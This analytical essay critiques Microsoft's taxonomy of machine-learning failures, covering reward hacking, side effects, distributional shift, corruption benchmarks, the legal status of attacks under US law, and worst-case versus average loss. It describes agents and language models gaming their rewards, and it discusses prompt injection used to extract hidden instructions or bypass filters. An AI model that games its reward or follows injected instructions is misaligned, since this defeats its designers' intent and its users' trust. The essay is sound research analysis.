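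Leike and colleagues tested a version of this in a boat race. The agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, and R* counts its progress around the track. Stepping back and forth over one arrow tile earns as much reward as sailing around the track. They trained agents with two standard algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, and both learned to step back and forth. In another task, the agent earns reward for tomato plants that look watered, and putting a bucket over its head makes them all look watered. Both algorithms learned to use the bucket.

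Amodei and colleagues argue that these mistakes have common causes. Designers can rarely measure what they want directly, so they reward a proxy. More complicated systems have more loopholes, and an agent with a wide enough range of actions might tamper with the device that computes its reward. Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as agents grew more complex, and current language models do hack their rewards.

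Their examples also go beyond reinforcement learning. In one, researchers tried to evolve a timekeeping circuit with a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by repeated variation and selection. The algorithm instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby PC. The fault is the same, but Microsoft's definition excludes this case because it mentions only reinforcement learning.

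### Side effects

In the example that Microsoft quotes for entry 13, a robot knocks over a vase while moving a box. Using the reward values common in the gridworlds, its reward might be

R = 50 × (1 if the box arrives, otherwise 0) − (number of steps)

Suppose the direct route takes 8 steps and goes through the vase, while the route around it takes 10. The direct route earns 42 points and the detour 40. The formula leaves out the vase, which amounts to valuing it at zero, so saving two steps is enough to make the route that breaks it score higher. A penalty of more than 2 points for breaking the vase would make the detour the better choice. But the room also contains electrical sockets, walls and people, and the designer would have to set a penalty for harm to each of them.

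Microsoft's example is a thought experiment. Siva Kumar and colleagues could have used a real one from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which they cite for their next entry. In that experiment, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The short route pushes the box somewhere the agent cannot move it back from, while a longer route leaves it movable. R* deducts 5 points if the box is stuck against a wall and 10 if it is stuck in a corner, while R deducts nothing. Both algorithms learned to ignore what happened to the box.

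Penalising disruption in general would be more convenient, but disruption is difficult to define. Amodei and colleagues consider penalising every difference between the room's present state and its initial one, but an agent with that penalty would also resist changes that other people make. The penalty could instead compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing. This avoids the problem, but doing nothing isn't always harmless, for example when the robot is already carrying something heavy. Leike and colleagues add that such an agent might finish its task and then undo the result, to restore what would have happened without it. Another proposal is to penalise the agent's influence over its surroundings, but an agent might then destroy a vase to remove its own option of breaking it later.

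### Distributional shift

A model is trained on data from one distribution, p₀, and then used on data from another, p*. Amodei and colleagues want the model to often perform well on p* and to detect when it is performing badly. Detection matters because models can be confident when they are wrong. The researchers had seen this in speech recognisers trained on clean recordings and then used on noisy ones. If a medical classifier is confident in a wrong diagnosis, people may not think to check it.

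Siva Kumar and colleagues describe entry 14 as a system "tested in one kind of environment" that cannot adapt to others. Their own example, the lava task by Leike and colleagues, shows that "trained" would be the right word. In the task, an agent has to cross a lake of lava by a bridge. It earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per step, so a crossing in ten steps would score 40. Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps on one layout, then moved the bridge up or down by a single cell. On the new layouts, Rainbow's average score was −72.5 and A2C's was −78.5, even though the researchers had discarded the worst quarter of their training runs. Some agents ran straight into the lava. Others bumped into the same wall for all 100 steps of the episode, which Microsoft's summary of the experiment doesn't mention.

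Leike and colleagues deliberately trained the agents on only one layout, because training on many would have made the moved bridge a familiar sort of change. The experiment therefore shows how badly an agent can do after narrow training, but it doesn't measure how often deployed systems fail. As remedies, the researchers suggest that an agent could sense the lava and react to it, or learn a route that stays as far from the lava as possible.

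Researchers still study the problem on small grids. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the DeepMind suite to evaluate "shields", components that replace an agent's unsafe actions with safer ones. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies shifts by which part of the task changes. The agent's starting position, observations or reward may change, stationary obstacles may begin to move, or the agent's policy may be implemented differently. Microsoft's taxonomy has one entry for all of these, although a developer would need to test for each one differently.

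### Common corruption

Fog, blur and camera noise also produce inputs unlike the training data, so common corruption (entry 16) is a special case of distributional shift. It has its own entry probably because it has its own benchmark. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation pictures, each at five levels of severity:

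| Category | Types of corruption |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Researchers are meant to test models on these pictures without training on them. Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare every model with AlexNet, an older image classifier. If E(s, c) is the share of pictures that a model gets wrong under corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

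CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [the same sum for AlexNet]

The average over the 15 types is the mean corruption error, or mCE. A model can have a low mCE just because it was more accurate to begin with, so a second measure, the relative corruption error, subtracts each model's error on clean pictures before dividing. Suppose fog raises AlexNet's error from 44% to 80% on average, and a newer model's from 24% to 60%. The newer model's corruption error is 60/80, or 75%, but its relative corruption error is 100%, because fog raises both models' error by 36 percentage points.

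ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, got 23.9% of clean pictures wrong, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet, and had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7%. Its relative mCE was 105%, so by that measure it performed slightly worse under corruption than AlexNet. Some larger networks improved on both measures. ResNeXt-101, for example, had an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%.

The description of entry 16 also mentions tilting, which comes from a companion dataset, ImageNet-P. This dataset tests whether a model's prediction stays the same as an image changes slightly from frame to frame. When the image gradually changed in size, ResNet-18's prediction had a 15.6% chance of changing between consecutive frames.

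#### Results from 2025 and 2026

Image models have improved greatly on ImageNet-C since then, but part of the improvement may come from training on similar distortions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that models now train on huge collections of web pictures, many of them already blurred, noisy or compressed. To test models on something new, they invented six artificial distortions, such as covering a picture with stickers or rebuilding it as a mosaic of other pictures. One large model recognised 99.8% of clean pictures, but only 45.2% of the mosaics and 24.6% of the pictures with stickers. After training on the distortions, it recognised 80.6% of the mosaics and 67.4% of the pictures with stickers, so the distorted pictures still held enough information to identify many of the objects.

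Familiarity doesn't explain everything, though. The researchers also tested 19 people in a laboratory, and the best models matched or beat the best of these people on most of the new distortions. A few years earlier, people had been far ahead on tests of this kind. The models' mistakes often differed from people's, which suggests that the two reached their answers in different ways.

Models that answer questions about pictures have a more uneven record. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested 11 of them under 133 combinations of distortion and severity. On a test of visual understanding, most mild distortions lowered scores by at most one percentage point. Severe darkening lowered them by 1.6 points on average, but a mild frosted-glass blur, which looks much less serious to a person, lowered them by 8.1. The worst distortions were enlargement by resampling and elastic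 stretching, which lowered scores by up to 34 points. Turning pictures upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 graded distortions at their highest severity.

*Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026) also found no steady link between severity and accuracy. One model's accuracy on overexposed pictures rose from 56.8% at the lowest severity to 60.5% at the highest. This rise is more likely due to chance than to a benefit of overexposure.

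Given these results, Microsoft's examples of brightness, fog and noise seem dated as a guide to what developers should test. Software routinely resizes pictures before passing them to a model, so a developer's own code could do more damage than bad weather. However, Saxena and colleagues tested only open-weight models with at most 30 billion parameters, and the strongest commercial models may be less fragile.

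### Natural adversarial examples

Entry 15 concerns ordinary, unaltered inputs that a model gets wrong. According to Microsoft's summary table, the system "fails owing to hard negative mining", but hard negative mining is a way to find errors, not a cause of them. It means running a model over a large pool of examples and keeping the false positives.

The source for the entry is *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018). Siva Kumar and colleagues write that it shows how hard negative mining can confuse a system, but Gilmer and colleagues only suggested that hard negative mining on the web might find such pictures. The pictures they collected were ones that people had used to fool Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. They included a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. The passage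 is about attackers, which makes it an odd source for an unintentional failure. Gilmer and colleagues also define an adversarial example as an input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, so a "natural" adversarial example is a contradiction under their definition.

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues had published a better source, *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), four months before Microsoft's list. They searched systematically for such pictures. For dragonflies, they downloaded 81,413 photographs and removed those that a pair of ResNet-50 classifiers got right or nearly right, which left 8,925. They then limited how often the same confusion could occur, which cut the number to 1,452, and picked 80 clear photographs by hand. Their full dataset, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 pictures in 200 categories.

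DenseNet-121, a classifier the researchers had not used to select these pictures, got about 2% of them right. Ordinary classifiers scored 90% or more on standard pictures from the same categories, and the researchers estimated human accuracy on ImageNet-A at about 90%. Accuracy in everyday use should be higher than 2%, because the researchers had removed the easy pictures, but the result shows that different models fail on the same pictures.

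Hendrycks and colleagues also looked for the causes of these failures. Models relied too much on colour, texture and background. They associated snow with shovels, and feeders with hummingbirds, because these pairs often appear together in training pictures. One classifier labelled successive frames of a swimming alligator as, among other things, a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. Ten times as much training data raised accuracy by less than ten percentage points, while better network designs helped more. Developers could act on these findings, but not on the phrase "hard negative mining".

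### Incomplete testing

Entry 17 also relies on Gilmer and colleagues, who discuss a stop sign blown over by the wind in their criticism of research on small adversarial changes to road signs. A self-driving car has to cope with signs that have fallen down or were never there, and with pedestrians who wear pictures of signs on their shirts. Making its sign detector resistant to tiny alterations is a doubtful gain if the detector then misses ordinary signs more often.

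The example is good advice but fits poorly in a list of ways systems fail, because incomplete testing is a lapse by developers. Testing would have revealed the car's problem, but the lack of it did not cause the problem, and the same lapse could allow any of the other five accidents. Even a perfect sign detector would not help when there is no sign to detect, so the remedy has to be in how the car approaches junctions. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, makes the more general point in a subsection of his own, arguing that standard test sets often differ from the conditions of use and that researchers should try to approximate those conditions.

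### What Microsoft left out

Microsoft did not adopt two of the problems described by Amodei and colleagues, and scalable oversight is the one closer to reward hacking. In the office, the right standard for the robot's work might be how satisfied the user would be after inspecting it for several hours. Nobody can do this for every training example, so the robot learns from a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible. It should throw away a sweet wrapper and keep a lost phone, but it cannot ask about every object it finds. Amodei and colleagues propose methods in which the agent sees its true reward in only a small share of cases and learns which easily checked signals predict that reward.

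The entry on reward hacking describes only the result of this problem, though it arguably covers the case because the easy-to-check question is a stated reward that differs from the intended one. A team that reads the entry will ask whether its reward is right, but may not ask how much of the system's work it has the resources to check. A team that already knows its reward is imperfect most needs to answer the second question.

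The other omission, safe exploration, matters because an agent's experiments can do lasting damage. The cleaning robot may benefit from trying different ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Leike and colleagues tested this with a robot that is on an island and breaks if it enters the water. Both algorithms learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. The researchers had also given the agents their distance from the water, but neither algorithm could use it as a constraint.

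No entry on Microsoft's list covers harm during training. This omission matters little for an image classifier, because a wrong guess in training hurts nobody. Agents that learn in simulation are also fairly safe, and engineers can often program a few protective rules, such as making a robot helicopter climb when it gets too close to the ground. The omission matters more for systems that keep learning in the real world, particularly when their designers cannot list every dangerous action in advance.

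Microsoft gave little evidence from real use for the three problems it did include. Its examples are a spreadsheet, a thought experiment and a toy grid. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five original problems to real-world cases and looked for difficulties that the original framework did not adequately address.

### Whether the definition fits

The first half of Microsoft's phrase "formally correct but completely unsafe" may come from Amodei and colleagues, whose section on reward hacking uses "formally correct" to describe solutions like the circuit that became a radio. The two scores in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, R and R*, can be used to test the definition. An outcome that is formally correct but unsafe has a high R and a low R*, which is possible only if the two scores differ.

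| Entry | What it names | Does the result satisfy the stated objective? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 Reward hacking | A way of failing | Yes, the trick earns the reward |
| 13 Side effects | A way of failing | Yes, the box arrives |
| 14 Distributional shift | A change in conditions | Not in Microsoft's example, where the agents lost reward |
| 15 Natural adversarial examples | Inputs found by a search | No, the label is wrong |
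| 16 Common corruption | A kind of input | No, the label is wrong |
| 17 Incomplete testing | A lapse by developers | It depends on what the test would have found |

The definition clearly fits only the first two. One could argue that it also fits the image classifiers, because they met their stated objective of doing well on the training pictures, and that objective gave no weight to fog, just as the robot's reward gave none to the vase. But the measure used in training would count a wrong label as an error if anyone applied it to foggy pictures, while the robot's reward would not register the broken vase at all. The looser reading, that the code ran as written, covers every entry except perhaps the last, but it also covers most of the eleven attacks, since a model fooled by a doctored image is running as written too.

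"Completely unsafe" is also too strong. Mislabelling a photo of a dragonfly is harmless, and errors like those on ImageNet-C become dangerous only when something like a car's steering depends on the classifier's output.

The definition blurs a distinction that affects what developers should expect from better systems. Leike and colleagues note that an agent which becomes more robust also earns more reward, so ordinary training pushes agents towards solving robustness problems. Training does not push an agent to correct a faulty reward, and a more capable agent may exploit it better. They conclude that safety researchers should probably give priority to specification problems.

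## The case for one list divided by intent

When a self-driving car ignores a stop sign, investigators may not know at first whether anybody caused the failure. Someone may have put a sticker on the sign, a contractor may have trained a backdoor into the car's sign detector, fog may have blurred the sign, or wind may have knocked it over. Investigators will look for an attacker if they have only a list of attacks, and may never consider one if they have only a list of accidents. This is the best argument for putting both kinds of failure in one document. Siva Kumar and colleagues don't argue from an incident like this, but it fits the need they describe for a shared vocabulary among developers, incident responders, lawyers and policy makers.

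Dividing failures by intent makes it easier to choose a remedy. Siva Kumar and colleagues hope that policy makers will distinguish between causes before deciding how to respond. A sticker put on a stop sign to fool a self-driving car is a matter for the police as well as engineers, while a failure in fog raises the question of whether the manufacturer tested the car in fog.

Four of the five authors had already examined the legal side in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues, 2018), which discusses a consumer drone that causes damage after an adversarial example fools its image recognition. The attacker is to blame, but the manufacturer may also have been negligent. Courts have generally not held software companies liable for attacks on their products, and in 2018 there was no industry standard that a court could use to judge whether a developer had been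 careful about adversarial examples. There was no standard for reward hacking either. A lawyer who wants to know what counts as careful development therefore has reason to read both halves of the list.

But intent can be hard to assign. The taxonomy lists Tay, the chatbot that learned abuse from its users, as a case of poisoning, which is an intentional failure, and Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack at the time. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) labels the same incident accidental. Both labels are defensible, since some users set out to corrupt Tay and Microsoft did not foresee that they would. With a single list, people at least have to choose between the labels or explain why they can't.

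### Older lists of both kinds

Computer scientists had listed deliberate and accidental failures together long before 2019. In 1994 Peter Neumann published a table of ten sources of computer-related risk, which Scott and Yampolskiy reproduce. The table includes wilful misuse alongside program bugs, wiring faults, operators' mistakes and acts of God.

In 1994 Carl Landwehr and three colleagues published a taxonomy of security flaws in computer programs. They first divided the flaws by whether somebody had introduced them on purpose, then divided the intentional ones into malicious and non-malicious. Ten years later Algirdas Avizienis, Jean-Claude Laprie, Brian Randell and Landwehr combined the vocabularies of reliability and security engineering in a single scheme. They classified every fault by several attributes at once, including whether it was natural or human-made, whether the person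 responsible acted deliberately, and whether that person meant harm. For example, a designer who knowingly accepts a weaker component to save money creates a deliberate but non-malicious fault.

Siva Kumar and colleagues cite none of these works. The works support listing both kinds of failure together more than they support making intent the main division. Neumann's table has no such division, and for Avizienis and colleagues intent was one attribute among several. Landwehr and his colleagues did start with intent, but they meant the intent of whoever created the flaw, while Microsoft's taxonomy uses the intent of whoever exploits it. If a programmer carelessly leaves room for a buffer overflow and a criminal uses it, the flaw is inadvertent in Landwehr's 1994 scheme and the failure is intentional in Microsoft's.

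### What the taxonomy changed at Microsoft

The one finding Siva Kumar and colleagues reported from their consultation with Microsoft teams and 23 outside partners was that software developers and lawyers who were shown a machine learning failure often likened it to a familiar attack such as data exfiltration, the theft of data from a computer system. The researchers therefore tried to show how machine learning failures differ from ordinary software failures.

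According to the web version, the taxonomy also led Microsoft to change its Security Development Lifecycle, the process its teams follow to build secure software, across the whole company. Data scientists and security engineers could use the taxonomy's terms when identifying threats to a system before its release, and incident responders got a bug bar for machine learning.

The paper calls the consultation a usability study but gives no method or data for it. It doesn't report how many people took part, which failures they saw, how often they made the comparison with data theft, or what changed in the taxonomy as a result. It also doesn't compare teams that used the taxonomy with teams that didn't. The changes at Microsoft are easier to believe because the company published the threat modelling guide and the bug bar. But those documents deal mainly with attacks, so they are weak evidence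 that engineers benefited from having accidents on the same list.

#### How other practitioners think about attacks

Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) support the finding about familiar attacks with much better documentation in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*. They interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees, for about 40 minutes each, and asked them to draw their machine learning systems and mark where an attacker might strike. They date the interviews to 2019 but also write that the COVID-19 pandemic forced them to hold the interviews online, so the interviews probably took place after Microsoft published its list.

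When discussing attacks on models, participants often drifted into ordinary computer security. One said membership inference would be possible "only if you break in", although it needs only queries. Another took "backdoor" to mean a malicious Python module. A third thought an attacker would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure to poison the model, although poisoned data could arrive in users' own uploads.

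The participants did make some distinction between attacks on machine learning and ordinary security threats, though. Bieringer and colleagues labelled each threat mentioned and counted which ones occurred together. Model stealing and theft of code appeared together six times, but membership inference and data breaches only twice, although eleven people mentioned data breaches. Participants accepted ordinary security threats as a fact of life, while seven of the 15 doubted that anybody had the motive or the ability to attack their models. Five did not mention such attacks until the interviewers asked.

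One result from Bieringer and colleagues' interviews suggests that a combined list could be useful. Eight participants described measures that make attacks on a model harder, but they had often introduced them for other reasons. Some had people checking the system's output, and some retrained the model on cases where it was unsure, to make it more accurate. These developers were already working on accidents and did not realise that the same work might help against attackers. However, the researchers did not ask about accidents as a separate subject, so we can't tell from the interviews whether a combined list would have made the connection clearer.

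A person's training may also affect which half of the list seems important. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals and found that a background in security was associated with concern about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning was not. The contrast is fragile because the sample is so small. The two tests for security gave p-values of 0.017 and 0.035, and one of the tests for machine learning gave 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Still, like the interviews, the survey suggests that many people who build models have not learned to think about attackers.

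### Who used both halves

MISP, an open-source platform on which organisations share information about cyber threats, has tags for all seventeen failures in the taxonomy, and its descriptions of the attacks include the answers about access. An analyst can label an incident as reward hacking as easily as poisoning. The tags contain copying errors, though. Two attacks are numbered 10, and the tag for physical adversarial examples has the description of reprogramming. The tags' existence doesn't show that analysts use them, and the errors suggest that nobody has checked them very carefully.

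*Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, written for US national security agencies, advises them in its guidance on engineering to keep up with research on both intentional and unintentional failures, and cites the taxonomy for examples of each. It also adds a kind of accident missing from Microsoft's list, in which several AI systems that were developed and tested separately behave unexpectedly when they interact. A version of the document became an appendix to the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which went to Congress and the White House in March 2021. This is the clearest sign that the vocabulary reached policy makers. Its use of the taxonomy was not entirely independent, because the document's first author, Eric Horvitz, was Microsoft's chief scientific officer.

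Security researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center, which handles reports of software vulnerabilities, used only the taxonomy's eleven intentional failures and left out the other six. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) describe the taxonomy's purpose as providing a common vocabulary for adversarial machine learning. They suggest treating the eleven failures as candidates for the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of the types of flaw that cause security problems. The catalogue already had an entry for systems that handle adversarial perturbations badly, so they thought at least ten more were needed.

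The vulnerability specialists had a narrower job than the agencies and reasonably took only the half of the list that fitted it. They define a vulnerability as a set of conditions that allows someone or something to violate a security policy, and a vase broken by a robot would rarely count. But their choice weakens the claim that different professions need one list, even though the agencies found both halves useful because they had to worry about everything that could go wrong with a system.

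### The access column and US computer crime law

The taxonomy's access column lists seven of the eleven attacks as violating no traditional notion of access. In a perturbation attack, according to the paper version, the attacker prepares the altered image offline and then submits it as any customer would, so "it feels like the attacker is not misusing the system". Poisoning Tay required only a Twitter account.

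The four positive answers are less certain than they look. Siva Kumar and colleagues say a malicious provider misuses access that a customer has entrusted to it, but add that there may be no access problem, depending on the contract. They make a similar reservation about backdoors. They also blame "a trusted party" for exploits of software dependencies, although their example is an adversary who sends a corrupt image, which a stranger could do.

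#### Access and damage

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute, contains two relevant offences. The first is accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, and obtaining information. The second is knowingly sending a program, information, code or command and so intentionally causing damage without authorisation. The statute defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of a system, a program or its data. The taxonomy's access column relates mainly to the first offence.

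*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020), two of whose four authors also worked on the taxonomy, applies both offences to eight of the attacks. It assumes that the attacker has a valid account on a paid service whose terms of use resemble Google's. At the time, federal appeals courts disagreed about what it meant to exceed authorised access. Three held that a user must get around a technical barrier, while four took a broader view, under which breaking the terms of use could be enough. The table compares the paper's results with the 2019 taxonomy's access column.

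| Attack | Access column, 2019 | Access offence, narrow view | Access offence, broad view | Damage offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | No | No | No | No |
| Model inversion | No | No | Possible | No |
| Membership inference | No | No | Possible | No |
| Model stealing | No | No | Possible | No |
| Reprogramming | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning | No | No | Possible | Yes |
| Supply chain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible |
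| Software dependencies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The access column matches the narrow view in all eight cases. It is a poor guide to the damage offence, because poisoning and reprogramming may be crimes even though the attacker breaks no access rule. A lawyer would therefore be wrong to read "no" as "probably legal" for either attack.

The damage column is open to argument. In 2018, *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* suggested that prosecutors could treat a cheque altered to fool a bank's image recognition as code that caused damage, because the bank lost money. The 2020 analysis finds no damage in this kind of attack, because the altered input leaves the system and its data intact. That reading is closer to the statute's definition. But the same reasoning should apply to reprogramming, which also leaves the model unchanged and only sends it unusual inputs. The 2020 analysis says that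 reprogramming impairs the system's integrity or availability, but doesn't explain the difference.

Poisoning a chatbot like Tay poses another problem, because Tay was supposed to learn from whatever people said to it. The 2018 paper raises the questions of when harmless messages become malicious and when such a system counts as damaged, and the statute offers no obvious answer to either.

#### After *Van Buren*

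The Supreme Court settled much of the disagreement about access in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police officer, had looked up information in a police database in order to sell it. In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar (2024) describe the Court's test as whether a gate is up or down. Users exceed their authorised access if they enter files, folders or databases that are closed to them. They don't exceed it by looking up information they are allowed to see, even for an improper purpose, so Van Buren had not committed this offence.

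*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* had predicted a narrow ruling and favoured one. It argued that terms of use deter honest researchers but rarely criminals, and that companies unable to rely on them would have a reason to build better technical defences. The ruling also made the taxonomy's access column a better guide to the law than it had been in 2019, when a court in Texas or Illinois might have held a breach of the terms against the user.

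In a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether contractual limits count as gates or only technical barriers do. Language models make it hard to say where the gates are. A prompt injection may get a chatbot to reveal hidden instructions or produce material that its filters should block. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* finds a reasonable case that this violates the statute, even when the person is testing the system in good faith. An article in Lawfare also argues that using prompt injection to get past a code-based restriction is access without authorisation.

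Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* reaches the opposite conclusion about indirect injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent later reads. The attacker edits only their own content, and the agent has permission to read it, so on a strict reading nobody bypasses an access restriction. The two positions partly concern different attacks, but they show how hard it would be to give prompt injection a one-word entry in the access column. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) still describes the statute's application to attacks on AI as a significant open question.

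#### Copying a model through its answers

Model stealing has become a subject of commercial disputes since Microsoft published its list. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trained its own models on the answers of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic made similar accusations against DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, which it said had used large numbers of fraudulent accounts.

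*Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* warned in 2018 that the law might protect models less than their owners expected. It quotes BigML, one of the services in the model stealing experiments, as replying that intellectual property law would deter thieves. But copyright protects how software is written, not what it does, and a copy built from a model's answers need not share any code with the original. Trade secret law may help if the owner took reasonable precautions to keep the model secret. Terms of use can forbid copying, but they bind only the people who accepted them, so if a thief publishes the copy, the owner has no contract with those who download it.

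*Van Buren* makes the access offence hard to prove against a customer with a valid account. The Court also indicated that a company can sue under the statute only for technological harms, such as damage to files, which probably don't include lost business. Breach of contract is then the more natural claim. The fraudulent accounts complicate this, because a company that a provider has banned or excluded may be using deception to get past a barrier to access. The taxonomy's "no" for model stealing is therefore right for an ordinary customer, but much less certain for someone who got an account by lying.

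### Intent without malice

People can deliberately attack a system for good reasons. In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) point out that a face recognition system can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. They describe useful purposes for several of the attacks Microsoft lists. Membership inference could show people that a company had used their photographs to train a face recognition model, which might help them sue. Photographers could perturb pictures of a demonstration before posting them, so that software would not identify the demonstrators. Extracting a lender's model could reveal whether the lender considers race or gender.

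The objection matters because engineers who see an attack on a list will usually try to stop it. Albert and colleagues imagine a surveillance state that faces protesters in masks and adopts software that recognises partly covered faces. The protesters turn to clothing and then glasses designed to fool the software, and the state hardens its system each time, until it stops using faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk. Every step is ordinary security work, and the protesters end up under closer surveillance than before. Albert and colleagues want vendors to refuse to strengthen systems against people defending their civil liberties. They acknowledge that the scenario is invented, but its techniques come from published research.

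Siva Kumar and Kendra Albert, who worked on both this paper and the taxonomy, have a fairly good reply. The taxonomy defines an intentional failure as one caused by an adversary trying to subvert a system for her own goals, which need not be bad. An engineer needs to know that somebody is choosing the inputs, and the technical problem is the same whether that person is a thief or a dissident. The taxonomy also includes a request for policy makers to consider where they should be especially sensitive to civil liberties.

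The entries don't always follow that neutral definition. Entry 7 describes an adversarial example as coming from "a malicious entity", and one of its examples is a pair of glasses that defeats face recognition. In 2018, four of the taxonomy's five authors wrote that dissidents under a totalitarian government should be able to use such glasses. Removing the word "malicious" would fix the description.

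The reply is also weaker for lawyers than for engineers, since motive can decide whether a case goes to court. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* notes that it could change that policy at any time. Older schemes separated deliberate acts from malicious ones, and Scott and Yampolskiy use four levels: accidental, negligent, intentional and malicious. The negligent level would be useful too, because a developer who should have foreseen an accident may owe compensation for it. Microsoft could add columns for malice and negligence and still keep its single list.

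## The case for keeping attacks and accidents apart

The main argument for separating attacks from accidents is that a safeguard against accidents may be useless against an attacker. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) illustrate this in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice attaches a CRC checksum, a short number that anyone can compute from the message. Bob repeats the calculation on whatever he receives and rejects the message if the numbers differ.

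Suppose the message is an amount of money, 250, and the checksum is the last digit of the sum of its digits, which is 7. (Real checksums are more elaborate.) If noise changes the amount to 260, Bob gets 8 instead of 7 and knows something went wrong. But if Eve wants Bob to read 950, she can work out the new checksum. She sends 950 with a 4, and Bob accepts it. To stop her, Alice needs a message authentication code, S = MAC(m, k), which also depends on a secret key k that only she and Bob have. Eve can still alter the message, but she can't compute the code that goes with it.

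Lin and colleagues define AI safety as avoiding unintended harm despite uncertain inputs, goals, data or conditions, and AI security as withstanding intentional attacks. These definitions correspond closely to the unintentional and intentional halves of Microsoft's list. They assign each field its own tools, with confidence thresholds and emergency shutdown for safety, and access control and input filtering for security. Lin and colleagues argue that a clear boundary would also help regulators, who could require testing before deployment for safety, and cybersecurity standards and incident response for security. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a 2026 survey, adopts these definitions and groups safety with robustness and security with privacy because each pair shares defences.

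The checksum example supports separating attacks from accidents less well than it seems to, because a message authentication code also detects noise. An accidental change makes Bob's check fail just as a deliberate one does. If machine learning worked the same way, defending against attackers would also protect against accidents without extra work.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

A developer who is worried about accidents wants a model f with a low average loss:

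A(f) = E[L(f(x), y)]

Here x is an input, y its correct answer, L the loss and E an average over the inputs that the model will ordinarily meet. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give a common formula for the loss under attack:

W(f) = E[max L(f(x′), y)], with the maximum taken over every x′ within a distance ε of x

The attacker starts from the same ordinary inputs but can replace each one with the nearby input that does the most damage. If the attacker can submit any input, only the worst one matters. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, describe accident prevention as minimising average loss and security as a minimax game, in which the defender tries to minimise the greatest loss an attacker can cause.

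W can't be smaller than A, because the attacker could always leave x as it was. A model with a low W therefore also does well on ordinary inputs. But the model with the lowest W may not have the lowest A, and Qi and colleagues cite research in which adversarial training made models less accurate on ordinary inputs. W also doesn't cover fog or any other accident that changes an input by more than ε. So a defence against attackers can't simply replace a defence against accidents the way the authentication code can replace the checksum.

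The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose a service has a million possible inputs, all equally common, and always fails on some of them. Ordinary users send it a million queries a day. An attacker who knows one of the failing inputs submits it 1,000 times.

| Failing inputs | Expected failures a day for ordinary users | Failures in the attacker's 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
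| 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one failing input, ordinary users see about one failure a day, and on more than a third of days they see none. A developer who starts with 100 failing inputs and repairs 99 of them has prevented 99% of the accidents, but an attacker who knows the last one succeeds as often as before. The repairs do make a failing input harder to find by random guessing, which would take about a million queries on average instead of 10,000. However, attackers often have better methods, such as following the gradient of the loss.

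Random testing, like random guessing, is unlikely to find a rare failure. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion tries. A few hundred or a few thousand samples are often enough to estimate an average, but they won't reliably find the worst case.

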